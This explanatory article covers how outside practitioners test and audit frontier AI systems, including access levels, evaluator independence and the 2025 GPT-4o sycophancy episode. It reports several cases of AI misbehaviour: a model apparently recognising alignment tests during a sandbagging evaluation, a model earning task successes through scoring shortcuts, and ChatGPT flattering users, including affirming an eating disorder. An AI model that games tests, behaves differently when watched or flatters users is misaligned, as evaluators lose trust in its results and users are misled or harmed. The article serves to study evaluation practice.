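# Participation of outside practitioners in AI safety evaluation and assurance

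## Who tests AI systems from outside the companies that build them

Outside practitioners in AI safety test, use, attack, review or investigate AI systems in ways relevant to safety, but do not work for the companies that build those systems. They include ordinary users, software engineers, academics, staff of nonprofit testing groups and civil servants. They focus mostly on frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A model can therefore drop out of this category as newer ones surpass it. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

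Companies that build AI systems test their own models and usually publish a summary, called a system card, at release. Some outsiders add their own measurements, while others check whether the developer's account is true.

### Testing and assurance

A safety evaluation measures what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections hold. An evaluator can test whether a model could help someone break into a company's computers by giving it a simulated network and recording how far it gets. To test the protections, the evaluator looks for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals and filters.

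Current models use tools to work through long tasks, and their scores depend partly on the software around them (the "harness") and on how much text they are allowed to process. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised that limit in simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments), performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Scores can also be too high. METR, a nonprofit, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured in the hours a human would need. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes through shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding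 those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Assurance means giving other people justified confidence in a safety claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. A test might produce a score on a set of virology questions, but someone relying on the claim also needs to know whether the questions cover the steps that are hard in practice, whether the version on sale is the one that was tested, and whether staff followed their own rules when a score came close to the limit. Finding this out takes documents and interviews as well as tests. OpenAI makes a similar distinction, using "evaluation" for a single test or measurement and "assessment" for the broader judgement about whether all the evidence supports a claim. An audit is a more formal assessment in which the auditor uses non-public information to check a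 developer's claims and practices against a stated standard.

OpenAI has adopted a format for safety claims from older safety-critical industries. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and the claim should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity, and it must state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. Full safety cases are still an ambition. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

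### What outsiders can see

Black-box testers send inputs to a model and study its outputs, using either the public product or an API, the interface through which other software calls the model. White-box testers can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers set in training), its architecture and its internal activity as it runs. Grey-box testers have an intermediate level of access, and might see the model's chain of thought (the text of its intermediate reasoning) or the probabilities behind each word it produces.

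Brundage and colleagues also use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to material that is not part of the running model, such as training data and training records, source code, system logs, internal documents, and "helpful-only" versions of the model, which answer any request, including harmful ones. Their longer list of things an auditor might request also covers how the company is run, and includes monitoring dashboards, computing logs, incident reports, approval emails, board minutes and interviews with staff. These sources show how a company used and supervised its model, which nobody can learn by sending the model questions.

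Most outside testers had only black-box access in December 2025, according to the same paper. The deepest arrangements it reports, with METR and with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, were limited to API testing, some internal documentation, chain of thought, helpful-only versions of models, private statements from the company and one staff interview.

### Seven groups and their terms

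| Group | Who brings them in | Who pays | What they see | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Nobody | Nobody | The public product | The developer, or anyone if the user posts it |
| Engineers at firms that deploy or connect to the models | Their employer | Their employer | The model's outputs and their own firm's logs | Their employer, sometimes the developer |
| Security researchers | Themselves, or a developer's reward scheme | Themselves, an employer or the developer | Usually the public product | The developer, often the public later |
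| Domain experts hired for red teaming | The developer | The developer | Unreleased versions, sometimes without safeguards | The developer; the public gets a summary |
| Nonprofit evaluators | The developer, for unreleased models | Donors and developers | Black-box access, in some cases grey-box | The developer, then the public |
| Auditors | The developer | Usually the developer | Internal documents and evidence | Company leaders, in some cases regulators; the public gets a shorter version |
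| Government institutes | The developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, sometimes internal documents | The developer and the government, sometimes the public |

Academics appear in several of these rows, depending on whether they work from the public product or under contract. Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from people with a stake in them. One main source is a paper by Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, and it advocates auditing. The other is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which prints excerpts from the company's contracts.

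Users and engineers at client firms notice faults because they depend on the product, though they rarely set out to do safety work. A firm considering a model will often try it on its own tasks before buying. Security researchers search for faults deliberately. Some work for specialist organisations such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Researchers who work uninvited may have to break a product's terms of use to study it. This has led to interest in safe harbours, which are promises not to sue, ban or prosecute researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules.

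Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. The domain experts that developers hire for this work may be biologists, doctors or speakers of a language that the company's staff do not know well. OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result.

The nonprofit evaluators are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, and guess that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI. Each nonprofit has its own focus, such as biological risks for SecureBio and white-box work for Transluce. Evaluators who test OpenAI's unreleased models sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish.

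Brundage and colleagues have in mind a kind of auditor that hardly exists yet, so the auditors' row mostly describes a proposal. One of the earliest examples they accept is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Demand may grow quickly, because California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

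Among the government bodies, the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. Governments seldom publish their assessments, though the UK institute releases more than the others.

### Before 2025

Academics and campaign groups had audited algorithms for years before anyone tested a frontier model from outside. OpenAI says it began supporting independent evaluations of early versions of its models with GPT-4, released in 2023. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company describes a larger exercise before the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them. Over the same period, government AI safety institutes in the UK and US tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before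 release. In 2024, nine countries and the European Commission formed a network of such institutes, partly to run joint tests.

### Three functions of third-party assessment

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes what its members want from outside assessors. It names three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

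Confirmation means that an outside assessor checks work the developer has already done. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or check the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. OpenAI asked for this kind of review before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and alter. Its staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to learn whether a malicious user could bring it to a high level of biological or cyber capability. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so assessors read the methods and results over several weeks and sent recommendations. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

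Outside assessors test whether a safety conclusion is robust by checking it with methods they choose themselves. Apollo Research did this when it tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. It set up a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to remove the model's knowledge or block its release, and GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that when Apollo read the reasoning traces, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples. This makes the correct answers weaker evidence of good behaviour, since the model may act differently when nothing suggests a test.

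Outside testers can supplement a developer's work where it lacks expertise or capacity. When assessing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a helpful-only model. The experts invented their own scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. OpenAI used the scores in deciding whether to release each system.

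All three functions begin with an invitation from the developer. The scheme therefore excludes users, engineers at client firms and uninvited security researchers, although some of what they do resembles robustness testing.

### Where outsiders can enter a model's life

For most of a model's training, only the developer's staff see it. Hired experts are a partial exception. Those who tested GPT-4o had snapshots of the model saved at different stages of training over several months. A newer exception is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works temporarily on the developer's premises and in its systems. Six people from Apollo Research are to do this at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

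Next, the developer uses the model internally, perhaps to write code or run experiments, often long before the public can use it. The customers and independent researchers who will later find many of its faults do not yet have access. Brundage and colleagues found that even contracted assessors typically could not see the systems a company was running internally. Apollo's pilot includes this stage. The gap matters because outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face arose at a much earlier stage of development.

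It is established practice for domain experts, nonprofit evaluators and government institutes to test models before release. Their access depends on the subject they are testing. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave versions with and without safeguards to the groups working on cybersecurity and biology, and let several other groups read the model's chain of thought. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors seldom get more than a few weeks and often get only days. An auditor can also review the developer's written risk assessment at this stage, before the company acts on it.

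After the model's release, users try it on problems that no tester thought of, engineers connect it to their firms' data and tools, and security researchers begin to attack it. The developer keeps changing the product, often without giving outside testers early access to the new version, so an evaluation from before the launch may soon describe a system no longer in service.

When something goes wrong with an AI system, the people affected are often the first to notice, such as users who report strange behaviour or engineers who find an intruder in their servers. Security researchers can try to reproduce the fault, and a government institute or an auditor can ask the developer for an explanation. Engineers at an affected firm can reconstruct much of what happened from the firm's own logs. But the developer holds the records of what the model was doing at the time and what the developer's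 staff knew, so outsiders depend on the company to share them.

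## The argument for outside participation and the objections to it

The case for outside participation in AI safety rests on five premises:

1. A developer's staff share blind spots.
2. A developer has an interest in favourable results.
3. Outsiders can get enough access and skill to find what staff miss.
4. Their findings reach someone who can act on them.
5. The gains exceed the costs in leaks, staff time, noise and false reassurance.

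The argument requires only one of the first two premises, since either would explain why a company's own tests fall short, but it requires all of the other three.

Developers give narrower reasons. OpenAI's Ahmad named three purposes in remarks reported by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy: outside red teamers look for novel risks, specialist assessors such as government institutes supply subject expertise, and independent research improves evaluation methods. He did not list the company's own interest in a good result as a reason. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders of frontier developers went further in September 2026, arguing that the industry should control the pace of its most advanced work and begin by taking in embedded evaluators, to whom their companies promised employee-like access.

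### Blind spots that staff share

People who build a model together tend to overlook the same things, so hiring more of them to test it helps little. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a model has a serious flaw and there is a 20% chance that it lies where no employee would think to look. Otherwise, each employee who tests the model has a 50% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The probability that ten employees all miss the flaw is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 20.1%. Almost all of that comes from the shared blind spot, so an eleventh employee would barely reduce it. Adding one outsider with a 50% chance of finding the flaw, whether or not it lies in the blind spot, would cut the probability to about 10%.

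| Who tests | Chance that everyone misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ten employees | 20.1% |
| Eleven employees | 20.0% |
| Ten employees and an outsider who finds half of all flaws | 10.0% |
| Ten employees and an outsider who finds one flaw in ten | 18.1% |
| Ten employees and an outsider who shares half of the staff's blind spot | 15.0% |
| Ten employees and an outsider who shares all of it | 20.0% |

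An outsider who misses the same problems as the staff adds no more than another employee would, so the first premise gives no reason to invite them. But a fairly poor tester who looks in different places is more useful than a much better one who looks where the staff have already looked.

Software engineers met this problem in systems such as nuclear reactor protection, where two separately written programs watch the plant and either can shut it down. The danger comes from inputs on which both programs fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why this happens more often than one might expect. They give each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program picked at random from all those a team might write will fail on x. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, with joint probability θ(x)². But some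 inputs are harder than others, and averaged over all inputs the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is never negative, so even teams that never speak to each other will write programs that fail together more often than they would by chance. The same formula applies to testers, with flaws in place of inputs and misses in place of failures. An employee in the example misses a flaw with average probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If misses were independent, two employees would both miss 36% of flaws. The variance adds 4 percentage points, making 40%. For ten employees, the figure would be 0.6% if misses were independent, but it is actually 20.1%.

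Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to teams that use different methods, A and B. The covariance between the two difficulties then replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If both methods tend to fail on the same inputs, the covariance is positive and the second program adds less than its own reliability would suggest. The covariance is zero for the outsider who finds half of all flaws wherever they lie. It would be negative for an outsider who did best where the staff did worst, and that outsider would help even more, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify that assumption for a real system. Engineers have to measure the dependence, and nobody seems to have done so for the staff and outside testers of an AI company.

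Experiments with ordinary software give some idea of how much diversity can help. In one from the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of a program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Even so, systems that took the majority answer of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some of these systems did worse than some single versions.

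Outside testers can share developers' blind spots, as happened in facial recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested vendors' systems, but *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that for years it failed to measure how error rates differed between demographic groups. It therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST changed its tests only after a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, had published an audit called Gender Shades.

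Frontier AI may have the same problem. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators who share a culture with AI companies will worry about the same failures and run the same tests. Many evaluators used to work for those companies. The best reply is to choose outsiders for their differences. Littlewood and Miller proved that when any single working version of a program is enough to prevent a failure, engineers should divide the versions as evenly as possible among equally good methods. With five versions and three methods, that means two, two and one. Outside testing usually meets the condition, because only one tester needs to find the flaw. A developer with five places to fill would then do better with a mix of biologists, security researchers and ordinary users than with five groups that all build the same kind of test.

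### The interest in a good result

Staff who find a fault may also have reasons to play it down. Raji and colleagues say, for example, that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became critical to its product plans. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

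The pressure is usually milder than that. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding test SWE-bench Verified, compares how companies ran that test. Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI settled on 477. Anthropic averaged its results over 5 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6, and 5 again for Opus 4.7. The essay attributes some of this variation to the chaos of launch weeks. If technical problems spoil three of ten planned runs when everyone else is ready to release the model, the staff may report five. People with a launch to make have then decided how much checking was enough, though nobody has falsified anything. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that companies use evaluations as marketing and offer them as a form of governance, and that both sides cite them in arguments over regulation.

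A developer also has good reasons to find and fix faults in its own products, since a dangerous product can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but it has much less reason to publish them. The incentive to find and fix them is also weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers put the needs of the police ahead of those of the neighbourhoods where officers use it.

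Researchers who study auditing in other industries have found that outside auditors often have an interest in favourable results too. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Financial auditors produced weaker audits when the client seemed likely to buy other services from them.

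AI developers have as much hold over evaluators through access as through money. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* points out that the companies decide who may test a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and reports that insiders have said they cannot criticise the companies publicly without losing access. The testimony is anonymous and the piece urges funders to move their money from evaluation to campaigning, but the incentive to avoid criticism is clear enough from the access arrangements themselves. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluation groups, while staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement around BP and Shell.

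Evaluators have responded by proposing rules to protect their independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for frontier developers not to own or govern the groups that evaluate them, have other significant business with them, or make payments that depend on the findings. It also calls for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, but in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) Bak-Coleman argues that it overlooks recent jobs at AI companies, pending job offers and the stakes that donors hold. The forum could close those gaps by revising the standard. He also argues that the standard cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. Evaluators cannot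 fix that problem through revision, because while a central fund can replace a developer's fee, only the developer, or a law that compels it, can give outsiders access to an unreleased model.

One reader who replied to the ControlAI adviser's essay defended the movement of staff, noting that financial regulators also recruit from the firms they oversee because few other people understand the business. The reader argued that critics would do better to point to bad decisions than to old employers. That is a fair answer to suspicion of individuals, but it does not address evaluators' fear of losing access, which the same reader thought was a much better criticism. Capture also harms some uses of an evaluation more than others. An evaluator who fears losing access next year may still tell the company about a flaw in private, even if the public does not find out.

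### Whether outsiders can know enough

In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was then drafting its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim unsubstantiated and sets out what testers can do at each level of access.

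Black-box testing finds real faults. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed an attack on an open model, whose internals they could inspect, and then tried it on the closed ones. But a finite number of questions cannot show that a model has no faults. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers given to self-described conservatives and liberals, but there will always be more questions to try. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably holds no usable information about the user's politics, which is better evidence that it doesn't pander than a long list of similar answers.

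Auditors who can fine-tune a model (train it further on a few examples) can also check whether dangerous abilities remain despite its safety training. Casper and colleagues cite outside researchers with access to widely used training datasets who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in them that others had missed.

People who say that only insiders understand these systems are partly right. Fine-tuning needs carefully chosen settings, which a developer's staff may have spent weeks or months finding. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside testing can be less rigorous because testers usually have little time and restricted access. More time would help, but the research on auditors suggests that it also makes evaluators more lenient. Aircraft makers have faced a related choice.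 Airbus used separately developed flight software on its A320, but Boeing rejected the idea for the 777 because, as Littlewood and colleagues recount, keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. Keeping outside evaluators at a distance may likewise preserve their fresh view but cause them to misunderstand the system.

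Much of the insiders' advantage, however, consists of code and records that a company can hand over, and outsiders can answer many questions with less. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because testers can easily repeat their queries and see how the system would behave in practice, with fewer of the risks that deeper access brings. This argument supports guaranteeing auditors black-box access, but the paper leaves open when they need more. Outsiders also do not have to match the staff's skill, since even the tester in the invented example who found only one flaw in ten was worth having.

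Outside evaluators also need to keep some tests secret from the developer, because a company that knows the questions can adjust its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue that a workable arrangement must protect the evaluator's unpublished tests as well as the developer's secrets.

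One objection is that there may not be enough competent outsiders. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, accept that the infrastructure for outside assessment may not exist yet, but argue that waiting would let poor practices become established. They suggest starting with the most powerful models and the riskiest uses. Dividing the work might also help. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes nine criteria for deciding whether companies, governments or third parties should design a given test, weighing a company's conflict of interest against the skill and information the work requires. A company might reasonably design a test that depends on detailed knowledge of its training methods, and let someone else run it.

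The employee-like access that the companies have promised would answer much of the objection about information. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that such access allows deeper and more flexible checks on how a developer uses its models internally, under stronger security controls. So far, practice has lagged behind the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but finds that they fall short of employee-level access.

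### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Raji and colleagues credit outside audits of older kinds of algorithm with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and the recall or redesign of products. The record for frontier models is thinner. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* says its author knows of no model that a company had to block, postpone or restrict before release because of an outside evaluation. Readers of the essay replied that laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now exist, and that legislators can more easily require a test if somebody already knows how to run it. OpenAI did revise its test procedure for gpt-oss after outside review, though that is a smaller achievement than changing a release decision.

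A company may also use a finding in its publicity. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They describe how public workshops on building projects can become a performance when a city requires them for a permit, with experts holding the workshop and ignoring what people say. Similar problems occur in auditing. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, citing a civil liberties organisation's method, while it faced legal action over how it had collected images of people's faces. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope, and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the results.

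Alarming evaluation results can be good for a developer's business because they also suggest that its model is powerful. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frontier developers have skilfully promoted mildly frightening findings about what their models can do, and that evaluators may come under suspicion of helping them. A contract cannot stop a company from promoting its model this way, but the terms of an evaluation can make the company's claims easier to check. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Readers who learn that the testers had API access and a few days can then give the company's press release less weight.

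### What outside testing costs

Outside access creates more ways for secrets and dangerous knowledge to leak, although Casper and colleagues think safeguards could bring the risk close to that posed by a company's own employees. It also takes staff time, often just before a launch, because employees have to prepare the systems, answer questions and read the reports.

The value of an outsider should be compared with what the same money would buy inside the company. Repeating one kind of test brings rapidly diminishing returns. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000. In the invented example, replacing the eleventh employee with an independent outsider lowers the chance of missing a flaw by 10 percentage points. If half of all models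 contain such a flaw, the outsider prevents a miss in one model out of 20, and is worth inviting if a missed flaw would do more than 20 times as much damage as the outsider costs. A fault that could help someone build a weapon would easily exceed that threshold, but an occasional rude answer may not.

More participants also bring more noise. Raji and colleagues review public complaint systems and find them useful despite their faults. Complaints about US nursing homes, for instance, predicted how the homes would do at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about the state of their streets, and one study found that restaurants' compliance notices misled inspectors and took up time they could have spent on real hazards. Someone has to sort the reports, and a developer should not treat a lack of complaints from one group of users as evidence that the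 product works well for them.

Participants bear some of the costs. Sloane and colleagues point out that users already improve AI systems through unpaid work, often without knowing it, and recommend asking for their consent and paying them. The ControlAI adviser similarly complains that professional evaluators use charitable and public money to do the companies' testing for free. Donations can therefore be poorly spent on work that saves the developer money.

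False reassurance is the most serious drawback, because it can leave people worse off than if nobody had tested. Suppose again that half of all models have the flaw. After ten employees have found nothing, the chance that the model has it is about 17%. If an independent outsider also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. But if the outsider shares the staff's blind spot, the chance stays at about 17%, while everyone who trusts the outsider's independence believes it is about 9%. They may then release a model that they would otherwise have held back.

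The UK AI Security Institute tries to prevent this by stating that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to declare any system "safe". Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them. Both responses assume that readers will pay attention to the caveats, which is optimistic when a company is advertising the result.

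The ControlAI adviser's deeper complaint is that outside evaluation lets developers continue until somebody else proves their technology dangerous. He argues that when experts warn that a technology might cause human extinction, its makers should have to prove it safe before they continue. A reader answered that in countries such as the United States, the burden of proof falls on the public until legislators move it. American drug companies did not have to prove their products safe and effective until a 1962 law, which followed a public outcry over one disastrous case and built on decades of weaker regulation.

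## Users and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Users noticed the fault within days, though OpenAI had failed to catch it before release. Users had also helped to cause it. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on user ratings, and released it largely because users in a trial liked it.

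### From rollout to withdrawal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new use of feedback, better memory of a user's earlier conversations and fresher data.

OpenAI then checked the combined model in four ways. It ran offline tests, which put a fixed set of messages to the model, on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly dealt with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company calls a "vibe check". A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it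 in an A/B test, which compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI had tested several candidate versions of the update on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the winning version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

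Only the vibe check raised doubts, and accounts of it differ. OpenAI says some expert testers found the model slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers chose to rely on good numbers despite the unease of a few experienced people. It was therefore mainly the company's measurements that missed the problem, since some employees noticed it but had no power to stop the launch.

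The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which the chatbot supplied. A complaint on OpenAI's own forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, described the model calling people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

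By Sunday, OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service outage.

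The users who invented business plans and illnesses to see how ChatGPT would reply were testing it themselves. Hong Shen and colleagues described this behaviour in 2021 as "everyday algorithm auditing". One of their cases was Twitter's automatic photo cropping. Users who suspected that it favoured white faces posted pictures containing both Black and white people and compared the results. Shen and colleagues argued that such users can find faults that organised audits miss, even if they know nothing about the algorithm.

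### How ratings can teach flattery

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In the April update, OpenAI added these ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to write answers that score well. The total score combined several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

Developers commonly set up this training to maximise the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses training of this kind. Suppose, to simplify, that a model can give either a flattering answer or a plain one. Let Δ be the total reward for flattery minus the total reward for plainness, and let β set how strongly the training resists change. The best solution then satisfies

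odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(Δ/β)

A moderate increase in the weight given to user ratings can turn a model that hardly ever flatters people into one that does so in almost half its answers. In an invented example, the model starts out flattering people in 10% of its answers and β is 0.1. A flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain one on the main reward signal but two points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total, Δ is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, and flattery falls to about 0.2% of answers. If they make up 40%, Δ is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, and flattery rises to about 45%.

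OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it describes a similar shift. In an early assessment, it said it believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the problem. Memory may also have made it worse in some conversations.

Meta's engineers had the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a program trained to predict thumbs-ups gave high scores to pleasantries. Users also tended to skip the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to reward the final answer, which favoured wordy answers over useful questions. In one version, the predicted preference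 for the new model rose to about 71% while real engagement fell. The team now uses ratings only to help choose examples for training. Its goal was engagement, however, so we can't tell from its results whether users were better off.

People may sincerely prefer a chatbot that is bad for them. The most direct evidence comes from a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026 and summarised in Lee (2026), *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*. They took about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing stories in which most commenters had blamed the writer. Eleven AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were keener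 to use it again. If these users had given the model a thumbs-up, their feedback would have been honest, but training on it would have made the model worse.

### What different kinds of user evidence can reveal

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and usage figures | Which version people prefer, over huge numbers of conversations | Why they prefer it, and harm that they enjoy or do not notice |
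| Complaints | Sudden changes in tone, and faults that nobody thought to test for | How common the fault is, and people who are content or too unwell to complain |
| Shared transcripts | The exact words, which other people can try to reproduce | Earlier messages, stored memories and personal settings that the user left out |
| Structured incident reports | The model version, date, settings and harm, in a form that allows comparison between cases | Cases that nobody links to the chatbot, and how many people used it without trouble |

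The transcripts that users posted probably did the most to expose the April update's flattery. A person whom ChatGPT calls a genius may take the compliment as a judgement of their work, but when hundreds of people post the same compliment, they can all see that it means nothing. Users in an A/B test see only their own conversations, which may help explain why they approved of a model that the public mocked a few days later.

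Public complaints helped much less with faults that developed gradually. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, these included the March version, which the company had just restored. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. There had been warning signs in March too, when Altman and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

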